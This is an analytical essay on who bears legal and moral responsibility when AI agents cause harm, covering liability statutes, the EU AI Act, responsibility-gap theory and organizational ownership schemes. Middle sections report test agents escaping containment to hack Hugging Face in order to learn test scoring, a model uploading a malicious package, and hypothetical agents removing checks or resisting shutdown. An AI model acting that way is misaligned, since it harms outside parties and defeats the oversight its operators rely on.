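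The law creates no new liability. An injured person still has to prove every element of an ordinary claim, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else was at fault. Suppose the invoice agent sent one supplier's bank details to another, and the first supplier sued. The company could argue that the provider was at fault, but not that the agent was.

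Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ask, in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by pointing to a system's autonomy. In California they now cannot, at least formally. But a company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behavior, which for a new kind of agent can come close to arguing that it acted on its own.

Other states may go further in particular fields. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 1, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

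### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must inform the provider and suspend its use.

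A deployer that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty belongs to the organization, not to the employee it assigns to oversight. That should make it harder for the organization to blame only that employee, though it could still discipline them.

These duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging duties and, like them, will cover recruitment software such as Workday's but probably not the invoice agent. The Act also doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee. A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time, though the text is ambiguous. On that reading, allowing 54 seconds for a three-minute check would be a breach.

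Fines don't compensate people who suffer harm. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so those people must rely on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company that paid an invoice twice.

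### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing broke into the systems of outside companies. These cases are harder than the duplicate invoice because the victims had not chosen to use an agent and had no part in the tests. The companies that built the agents were also responsible for running them, so there was no customer who could be made responsible under the usual terms.

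On July 21 OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

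Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, identifies faults in both the test setup and the models. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

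Anthropic deserves credit for looking beyond the misconfiguration, whereas Amazon attributed its December outage to user error. For most of the victims' claims, though, it would matter little whether the misconfiguration or the models were at fault, because Anthropic built the models and was responsible for how it tested them. The distinction matters much more for repair, since correcting the network settings would not make the models act more carefully.

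No human meant to attack these companies, which matters under laws that require intent. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. A person who did what the agents did could face prosecution, but prosecutors would struggle to apply the same offense to the AI company if nobody there intended the break-in. Ayres and Balkin describe the general problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many areas of law make liability depend on intention, and current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do.

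California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the community at large. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. Bonta claims the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

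California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). That allegation addresses the main defense that AB 316 leaves open. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This may be a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it's awkward in court, because a problem every lab has identified is difficult to call unforeseeable.

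Other states have acted too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and the title of its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the company's chief executive. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver rather than the company, but here the states are pursuing the company, perhaps because no single employee was visibly in charge when the agents got out.

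California's suit would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim and probably show that OpenAI had been careless. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, victims might no longer have to prove carelessness. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026. It has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

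### Sorting agents like animals

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, thinks the law needs a better way to distinguish between agents, and suggests one based on how the law has treated dogs and wolves. In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he rates agents on danger and *domestication*. Access to money, for example, makes an agent more dangerous. Domestication is how far someone controls the agent and can answer for it.

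| Category | Danger | Responsible owner | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumors about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

Weinstock cites the Charter of the Forest, an English law from 1217, as a model of how detailed such rules could be. It fined people living in the royal forests who didn't have their dogs' claws clipped. A modern equivalent might be a banking website that blocks any agent without a digital "collar" identifying its owner, or a shop that lets agents browse but not buy. Weinstock also suggests considering some form of legal status for agents, so that people could sue them.

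Some people tell Weinstock that the analogy is strained. Others doubt that true wolves can exist, because if a person makes an agent and that agent makes another, responsibility should still lead back to the person. Weinstock answers that there may one day be thousands of layers of agents, with no way to connect a harm to anyone at the top. He also points to agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten them, which he compares to stray dogs.

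Other scholars doubt that agents need a legal status of their own. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents an article arguing that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, rivers and Hindu idols can be legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Suing an agent that had legal status but no such officeholder and no money would achieve little. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, objects more broadly to sweeping reform, arguing that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume.

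Weinstock's scheme is most useful when nobody can find an agent's owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a known owner, and a workplace agent usually has several possible owners. The invoice agent can send money, so it probably counts as a pit bull under the scheme. An injured supplier would then look for the owner, but the scheme has no rule for dividing the loss between the provider and the company that uses the agent. *Acting with AI* is a more promising starting point for such cases because it focuses on how people and agents interact, including who controlled and authorized what.

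### A stricter duty for those who put a human in the loop

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology, Htin argues that rules like the EU's require a human to be present without making sure that the human can oversee the agent. This is a little unfair to the EU, since Article 26 mentions training, authority and support. But Htin makes a good point that the law requires oversight without defining how much a person can manage.

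The proposal builds on a test for negligence named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden (cost) of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs the invoice agent for a client and the client sues over bad payments. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a three-minute check costs $3. One payment in 100 is wrong, so P is 0.01. If each wrong payment costs the client $8,600 that it can't get back, P × L is $86, and the firm is negligent if it skips the check. If the client nearly always gets the money back and loses only $200 in staff time, P × L is $2, and skipping the check is reasonable.

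An automatic rule that blocks repeated payments might cost a few cents per invoice. Even if only a quarter of the errors were duplicates, the rule would prevent an expected loss of about 50 cents per invoice in the second case and far more in the first, so the firm should adopt it in both. The test therefore gives the firm at least as much reason to improve the system's design as to make the reviewer more attentive.

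Htin's difficulty is that B often has no clear value. If a hospital uses a model because it can see patterns in scans that doctors can't, no amount of effort lets a doctor verify it. B then approaches infinity, and nobody seems negligent. Htin would instead measure B by the cost of specific steps, through three legal duties:

- Deployers would have to design the human's role around what people can actually do. A judge might have to write down their own reasoning before seeing a risk score, for example, and operators would have to practice handling failures.
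- Developers would have to show that their systems were robust. If an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognized standard, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST.
- Both would have to keep monitoring the system after release and report failures. A developer that left a known flaw unpatched would be negligent.

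Strict liability is an alternative that makes developers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Its supporters argue that developers who bear the full cost will take every worthwhile precaution, and that courts don't have to work out how burdensome precautions would have been. Htin replies that strict liability would discourage innovation, could stifle open-source development, and is poorly suited to systems that change after release. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) rejects the premise that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary liability rules. If that is right, courts may need no special standard for AI.

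Htin's presumption against developers also comes closer to strict liability than Htin admits. Large providers can produce the paperwork to rebut it, but the small open-source developers Htin wants to protect often can't. Treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care creates a related problem. Following a framework can show that a company considered the risks of human review, but the company could complete every step and still give its finance manager 54 seconds per invoice. The first duty would solve this only if courts looked at the reviewer's actual workload as well as the documents.

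## Whether every error has one responsible person

The law can always settle who bears a loss, if only by leaving it with the victim, but that doesn't settle whether anyone deserves the blame. In the duplicate invoice example, the supplier, the manager, the provider and the employee who configured the agent all contributed to the payment, but none of them typed the wrong number. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether cases like this leave a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

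### The argument from unpredictability

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the usual rule, which holds a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, makes sense only if they can predict its behavior. The maker and operator of a machine that learns cannot do this, even in principle, so he thought it would be wrong to hold them responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his claim as a matter of degree, so that people become less responsible as they lose direct control.

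Matthias's argument is less convincing for routine work than for cases where an agent does something nobody had reason to expect. The finance manager could not have predicted that the agent would swap two digits in one search. But the agent gets about four invoices a day wrong, and paying a bill twice is an ordinary mistake in accounts payable. It is fair to hold people responsible for running a process with a known error rate and no safeguard, even if they could not have said which payment would fail.

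Someone also has to decide to use an unpredictable machine. Matthias himself, a former programmer, told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. That sounds more like a problem of regulating powerful firms than of finding a new concept of responsibility.

### Four gaps, and whether they matter

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, trace how the debate developed. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the gap into four:

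- A *culpability* gap means that nobody is fairly to blame for a harm.
- A *moral accountability* gap means that the people involved cannot explain what happened to those it affected.
- A *public accountability* gap means that citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body.
- An *active responsibility* gap means that the people who build and use a system don't recognize, or can't meet, their duty to prevent harm.

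These gaps can occur separately. For example, if nobody at the company knows why the agent searched for the wrong number, there is a moral accountability gap, but the manager may still be to blame for skipping a check. None of the four gaps is about money, so all of them could remain even if the company repaid the full loss.

Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether responsibility gaps are a real problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga place him among the philosophers who think existing institutions can handle whatever responsibility is left over. This seems right for the duplicate invoice. The supplier returns the money, somebody adds a rule that blocks repeated payments, and the company is no worse off if nobody deserves a reprimand. It works less well for the bank customers in Lee and colleagues' interviews, who wanted to know why the software had refused them, because compensation doesn't replace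 an explanation.

Other philosophers doubt that AI has created a new problem. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to older problems of collective agency and "many hands", where so many people contribute that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* treats AI's ethical failures as governance failures that begin with human design choices, even where the systems are opaque. On either view, an investigator should examine the organization more closely before concluding that nobody is to blame for an AI's error.

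### The responsibility cascade

Agents add many small steps between a person's decision and its result. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog article by SmarterArticles, describes the *responsibility cascade*, a framework from the journal Digital Society in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an agent's workflow. One model might draft the plan, another fetch the data, and a tool carry out the transaction, with no person deciding much at any point.

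Slides by Giessler (2026) summarize a similar idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls it "responsibility evaporation". The user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the system but did not choose the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behavior. Each is responsible, but not enough for that responsibility to have any effect.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the same difficulty when agents trigger one another, because responsibility then spreads across their owners, users and designers. It does not settle whether the owner, the user who triggered the agent or the deploying organization should be held responsible.

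These accounts describe a problem without measuring it, and "drains away" is ambiguous. It could mean that each person's share of the responsibility is too small to justify a reprimand, although the shares still add up to the whole. An organization can deal with that by making one person or department answer for everything. It could also mean that some of the responsibility belongs to nobody, so the shares add up to less than the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that the second can happen.

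### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga model people and AI agents as participants who influence one another. For each kind of outcome, an accountability scheme gives every participant a share of responsibility. They propose four axioms that a legitimate scheme must satisfy:

- **Attributability.** Participants can bear responsibility only if their actions affected the outcome.
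- **Foreseeability bound.** A participant's share cannot exceed their ability to foresee the outcome, measured as a probability from 0 to 1.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant must have a share above some minimum. If 100 participants had 1 percent each, a scheme with a 2 percent minimum would fail.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1, with nothing left over.

The theorem applies only if influence runs in a loop that contains at least one person and one agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of officials who review AI-drafted documents. If the AI systems don't react to the officials within the same decision cycle, there is no loop, and all four axioms can hold however autonomous the systems are. The invoice agent doesn't adjust to the manager's approvals either, so the theorem doesn't cover the duplicate payment.

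But suppose the company changes the agent to learn from the manager. The agent stops flagging suppliers whose invoices the manager usually approves, and the manager checks those suppliers less because there are no flags. A duplicate from a familiar supplier could then go unnoticed because each is reacting to the other.

The theorem also needs a measure of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply *executive autonomy*, how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, by *epistemic autonomy*, how far it forms beliefs independently of the supervisor. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product is A. If the loops contain several agents, A is the lowest of their products.

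The proof then takes three steps. Nobody in the loop can fully predict an autonomous agent, so each participant's ability to foresee the outcome is at most 1 − A, and the foreseeability bound limits their share to the same figure. If the loop has n participants, their shares add up to at most n × (1 − A). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible once A exceeds

1 − 1/|C_min|

C_min is the smallest loop that contains both humans and agents, and |C_min| is the total number of humans and agents in it. The table shows the threshold for three loop sizes and what happens when A is 0.7.

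| Participants in the smallest loop | Threshold | Largest share for each when A = 0.7 | Largest total | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.20 | None |

Larger loops can therefore tolerate more autonomy, because more participants can share responsibility. This is nearly the reverse of the responsibility cascade, in which extra steps make the problem worse. Both can be right, since adding participants makes it easier for the shares to total 1 but also makes each share smaller, which eventually violates non-vacuity.

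### Which axiom gives way

The manager and the learning invoice agent form a loop of two. If the agent scores 0.8 on both kinds of autonomy, A is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The manager and the agent can then each bear at most 0.36 of the responsibility, so 0.28 belongs to nobody.

If the company assigns the remaining 0.28 to no one, completeness fails. If it assigns the 0.28 to the manager, the manager's share rises to 0.64, which breaks the foreseeability bound and is a numerical example of Elish's moral crumple zone. If it assigns the 0.28 to the head of finance, who had no effect on the outcome in the model, it breaks attributability. Non-vacuity still holds, because the manager's 0.36 would satisfy any reasonable minimum.

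The remaining option is to reduce the agent's autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that auditing and transparency help only if they do this. If the approval screen showed the agent's searches, the manager might predict the agent's actions better, and epistemic autonomy might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. A would then be 0.48, just under the threshold. A log read a month later would not change A.

### How far the theorem reaches

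Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems. Every system below the threshold had no unassigned responsibility, and every system above it with a human-agent loop had some. But the program calculated the unassigned part from the theorem's own formula, so the test was almost certain to agree with the theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the test checks internal consistency and that nobody has yet measured these quantities in deployed systems.

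Tibebu and Shemtaga's detailed examples also use assumed numbers. A hospital with five physicians and three AI agents scores 0.175, below the threshold of 0.667. A trading firm with eight agents scores 0.621 and exceeds the threshold only when the pair raise the agents' autonomy to 0.7.

Few workplace agents are likely to reach the threshold. The lowest value the formula can give for it is 0.5, and A can never be higher than executive autonomy, so more than half of an agent's actions would have to be ones its supervisor wouldn't approve. The invoice agent makes the right payment 99 times out of 100, which would put its executive autonomy at around 0.01. Counting each search and tool call as a separate action might raise the figure, but if most of an agent's actions were unapproved, fixing that would be more urgent for the company than dividing the blame.

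The foreseeability bound is the easiest axiom to reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga define foresight as the probability of the outcome given what the participant did and knew. A manager who approves an invoice unread knows there is about a 1 percent chance that it is wrong. Taken literally, the axiom would limit the manager to 1 percent of the responsibility for a bad payment. The same limit would apply to a careless human clerk in a company without AI. A drunk driver who was unlikely to hit anyone on a particular trip would bear almost no responsibility for hitting someone. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below the threshold only by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1. Courts generally treat foreseeability as a pass-or-fail test, and someone who ignored a foreseeable risk can owe the whole loss.

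Another weakness of the proof is that it needs an outcome nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every loop of this kind produces one, because changing an outsider's action doesn't change the participants' decision rules. But it can change their decisions if the outsider supplies the information they act on. In the invoice case, the employee who configured the agent and the staff who maintain the supplier records are both outside the loop, and either could have prevented the duplicate.

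Even if the proof holds, it concerns responsibility divided among individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible for what its members cause together. Tort law already allows something similar through joint and several liability, which can make each defendant owe full compensation for a harm that can't be divided between them. An injured supplier also doesn't need to separate the manager's share of the responsibility from the agent's, since the employer usually pays for its staff's mistakes and can't avoid liability by blaming its software.

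Completeness suits some of the four burdens of owning an error better than others. The shares of an $8,600 loss must add up to $8,600, but one party's duty to explain doesn't reduce another's. The employee can owe a full account of the agent's settings while the provider owes a full account of the model. The theorem is most relevant to blame and sanctions, where an organization may feel it has to assign all of the fault.

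### Tracing the error step by step

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) follows responsibility through a workflow using Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions and cannot make promises for one another. From this he takes the *Downstream Principle*, which makes whoever receives something responsible for accepting it. He applies the principle to the software that runs the agent, the language model it uses and the tools it calls.

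In the duplicate payment, the language model's suggested search had two digits swapped. The agent software ran it and treated the empty result as proof that the company hadn't paid. The payments archive correctly returned nothing, because it held no payment under that number. The manager then accepted the agent's proposal. Burgess assigns ultimate responsibility for the agent to its owner, here the company.

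This is useful for finding where someone could have refused, and it needs only a decent log. It also tends to lead to the last person in the chain, and Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for using the service at all. He thinks people blame others upstream to deflect attention from their own part. In the accidents Elish describes, though, the blame went downstream to the operators. Accepting something makes a person responsible only if they had a real chance to reject it, and someone with 54 seconds per invoice has little chance to do so.

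Tracing also needs a last recipient, which a loop doesn't have, because the manager and the learning agent are each downstream of the other. Burgess seems to recognize the general difficulty when he writes that investigators "might be fortunate to find a single culprit" and will more likely have to compromise, and that in a system of many agents a chain of responsibility may have no logical end. Giving the owner ultimate responsibility is therefore a policy he adds to the tracing, and a sensible one, since the owner chose to run the agent and can stop it.

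*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) adopts a similar rule. It estimates each party's causal contribution from records of what the agent did and assigns the remainder to the institution. Ordinary users bear almost nothing unless they authorized the action or knew about the risk in advance. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's terms, assigning the remainder guarantees completeness by definition. But an exact division also requires someone to decide beforehand how to weight each kind of responsibility, so two companies with identical records could reach different answers.

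### Why the agent is a poor bearer of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga's scheme allows software to hold a share of responsibility. In a loop of one manager and one agent with A at 0.4, the manager can bear at most 0.6, and the other 0.4 has to go to the agent. If software cannot hold a share, that 0.4 is left unassigned, so the gap appears long before the threshold.

DeBardeleben (2026) explains in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* why holding the agent responsible would accomplish little. Human operators know before they act that they could lose their job or professional standing over a bad decision, and that knowledge can change the decision. An AI agent has no such stake. After an error, engineers can retrain the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but none of this gave the agent a reason to be careful when it chose the action. The sanctions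 fall on the people and institutions around it.

DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, either of which might hide a real fault. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk being found out. The agent has nothing to lose, however well it predicts, so it might correctly predict that the change would hide the fault and still make it if its task rewards finishing the run.

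Retraining resembles punishment in one way, since it can make a model less likely to repeat a mistake. DeBardeleben accepts that training improves behavior but sees it as engineering feedback that changes a product, unlike a sanction, which changes the future of the person who acted. The company that pays the invoices usually can't retrain the model.

Developers might one day build agents that care about their own survival or reputation, so that penalties would deter them. DeBardeleben warns that such an agent might resist being shut down or hide its defects to keep its authority. The attack on Hugging Face gives this worry some support, since the agents' incentive to learn how their test was scored apparently led to the break-in.

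DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue" in that attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and no human directed them individually. But OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking techniques, made it less likely to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. People are responsible for those decisions, even though none of them chose to attack Hugging Face.

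Some people are more open to holding agents responsible. Burgess imagines society treating an AI agent first as an object, then as a minor, and eventually as a responsible individual. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of experts whether responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who answered, 72 percent agreed, according to SmarterArticles. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail.

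The usual alternative is to hold the company liable, as the law does with autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, but says liability affects the agent only through the company's decisions. The prospect of losing $8,600 won't make the invoice agent search more carefully. It might lead the company to block repeated payments, but the block has to be in place before the second invoice arrives.

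## Ways to assign responsibility inside an organization

Even when the law makes a company liable for its agent's mistakes, somebody inside the company still has to prevent the next one. In the invoice example, the company should have made one employee responsible for blocking repeated payments before the second copy of the bill arrived. Many firms haven't settled who that should be. IBM research reported in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) found UK companies split over where responsibility for AI lies.

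In version 1.5 of its framework, published on May 20, 2026 and updated on June 5, IMDA states, "As deployers, organisations and humans remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents." IMDA also explains why older ways of dividing that accountability fit agents badly. Companies usually tie duties to fixed workflows, but agents adapt as they go. Several teams handle an agent over its lifetime, which diffuses accountability, and supervisors tend to over-trust a system that has performed well.

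The table applies five proposals to the invoice company.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who checks | Who answers for the duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every agent | The owner, within a written charter | The manager who approves payments | The owner |
| Shared responsibility | The head of finance, the employee who configured the agent and the manager, each for one part | Each of them, for their own part | All three, in part |
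| Oversight graded by stakes | Whoever sets the payment limits | The manager for large payments, software for the rest | The manager above the limit, whoever set it below |
| Ownership of the error rate | The owner of the payment process | Reviewers, on a random sample | The owner, for the rate of errors and not for each one |
| Transfer at each delegation | Whoever hands over the task | Whoever handed it over | Each person in the chain, for what they handed over |

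### A named owner for every agent

Nearly all the ten governance practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Some companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training. The practitioners feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to switch them off.

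Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose that small and medium-sized companies give each agent a business owner, a technical owner, an entry in a register and a one-page charter. The charter covers the agent's purpose, users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. At the invoice company, the head of accounts payable could be the business owner and the employee who configured the agent the technical owner. After the duplicate, the head of finance would know whom to call and whose job it was to add a blocking rule.

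Naming an owner works only if that person has some power over the workflow. A company might name the finance manager, who already approves every payment. But if the manager cannot reduce the number of invoices, get more reviewers or change the agent's permissions, the title only formalizes their role as a moral crumple zone, the person blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. One simple check is whether the owner could stop the agent the same day without asking anyone.

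An owner can also have too many agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *span of control* from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They give no figure for agents because the right number depends on the task and on how much reliability matters compared with cost. Suppose an owner needs half an hour a week per agent to read error reports and review changes. One full-time owner could then look after 80 agents, and a company with 2,000 would need 25 owners. If it named only five, every agent would still have an owner in the register, but each would get only six minutes a week.

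Registers also go out of date when people change jobs. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default when nobody can reach the human supervisor. A company could apply the same rule to ownership, so that an agent stops making payments if its owner leaves and nobody takes over. That would be inconvenient, but the company would quickly find out that the owner had gone.

### Responsibility shared by those who scoped, built and approved the agent

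IMDA offers a sample division of duties among four groups. Senior decision makers set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report problems.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can combine shared duties with a named owner. PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the application serves a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. The technology risk team advises on controls, the firm's AI development unit builds the system and monitors changes in the underlying model, and specialists review each draft before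 anyone relies on it. The case study includes no figures on errors. Oversight is also easier here than it would be at the invoice company, because a specialist has to read a draft to use it, while a payment can go through without anyone reading the invoice.

With the duplicate payment, a purely shared scheme could leave three people with good excuses. The head of finance could say that the agent's permitted uses were reasonable, the employee who configured the agent could say that it had passed its tests, and the manager could say that the screen displayed "not yet paid". All three could be right. The error came from a mistyped search, and comparing the number in the search with the number on the invoice was not clearly anyone's job. The company could reduce this problem by listing likely errors instead of teams (a repeated payment, a wrong amount, a changed bank account) and writing one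 person's name beside each.

Sharing works better for some of the four burdens than for others. Explanation can be shared because each person can explain their own part, and the head of finance learns more from three partial explanations than from one person's guess. Sharing works less well for repair, because three people who could each add a blocking rule may each assume that someone else has done it.

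### Oversight graded by stakes and reversibility

Grading means focusing human attention where an error would do the most damage. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones and unusual ones, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Users can add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. Tomašev and colleagues apply similar reasoning after a failure. If the failed task is reversible, the system may give it to another agent, but if it is critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person.

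Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without asking. A user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can ask again. Users and organizations can also loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, which gives them some responsibility for whatever the looser settings allow.

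Suppose 50 of the 400 daily invoices are for $5,000 or more. Checking all 50 takes the manager two and a half hours and leaves time for 70 of the other 350. The $8,600 duplicate would get a full three-minute check, which should include a search for past payments. A $900 duplicate would have a one in five chance of being checked.

The amount is only a rough measure of the stakes, however. The company can probably recover an $8,600 overpayment to a supplier it has used for years, but it may never recover $400 if a fraudster has changed the bank details on an invoice. The smaller payment may deserve the closer check because the chance of getting money back depends on who receives it.

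A graded scheme also fails if the agent's mistake determines the grade. Koch and Wellbrock describe a "standard-case" agent that completes narrowly defined routine cases by itself and escalates every deviation. The duplicate had the right supplier, a matching order and a "not yet paid" label, so it would have counted as routine. Koch and Wellbrock advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments. For finance, they aim for an agent that checks the invoice against the order and the receipt, then prepares a report on exceptions.

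### Owning the error rate

A company could drop Romanchuk and Bondar's assumption of separate approvals and make one person responsible for the whole payment process. The manager would then check a random 120 of the 400 invoices each day, and the other 280 would go out without a human check.

If each invoice has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

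1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 0.70

The manager therefore has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one error that day, if they recognize every error in the sample. On a day with exactly four bad invoices, the chance is 76 percent.

The manager can learn little about the error rate from one day's sample but much more from a month's. In 20 working days, the manager would check 2,400 invoices and find about 24 errors. The owner could then estimate that between 0.6 and 1.4 percent of the agent's invoices were wrong. With that estimate, the owner could promise to keep the rate below a stated limit, to report it every month and to stop the agent if it rises. Someone who approves all 400 invoices can't make a comparable promise about each one.

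The owner also needs a rule for when to stop the agent, such as pausing it whenever a week's 600 checks find 12 or more errors.

| Agent's true error rate | Errors the manager expects to find in a week | Chance that the rule stops the agent that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6 | About 2 percent |
| 2 percent | 12 | About 54 percent |
| 3 percent | 18 | About 95 percent |

This rule would cause roughly one false alarm a year and would nearly always catch a tripling of the error rate within a week. It would miss a doubling almost half the time, so the owner might prefer a lower limit, even though it would cause more false alarms.

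Someone still has to decide whether a 1 percent error rate is acceptable. As with the Learned Hand test, a $3 check of each of the other 280 invoices isn't worth it if an error costs the company $200, but it is if an error costs $8,600. At $8,600 each, the unchecked errors would cost about $24,000 a day, and the company should hire more reviewers or stop the agent. The person who owns the error rate needs authority over both the reviewing budget and the agent, so it should probably be the head of finance or a deputy with that authority.

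The scheme also depends on the manager recognizing errors. If the manager spots only half the errors in the sample, the chance of finding one on a given day falls to 45 percent, and the estimated error rate will be half the true rate. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment with AI drafts, managers caught well under half of the planted errors. The owner can correct for this by planting fake duplicates and counting how many the manager finds.

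Sampling also changes how a company should read its approvers' records. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. With an agent this accurate, a careful manager would reject about 0.3 percent of all invoices and would reject none on three days in ten. A careless manager might also reject none, so a single day's figures wouldn't distinguish the two.

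A 99 percent success rate doesn't help the supplier whose payment went to the wrong account. A random sample can also miss rare, expensive mistakes. If it covers 30 percent of invoices, it has only a 30 percent chance of including the one that would cost the company half a million dollars. The owner would need to check all the largest payments as well, which leaves less time for the sample. With the 50 large invoices in the earlier example, the manager would have time for only 70 random checks, and the chance of finding an error among them would be about 50 percent.

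### Passing on authority and accountability together

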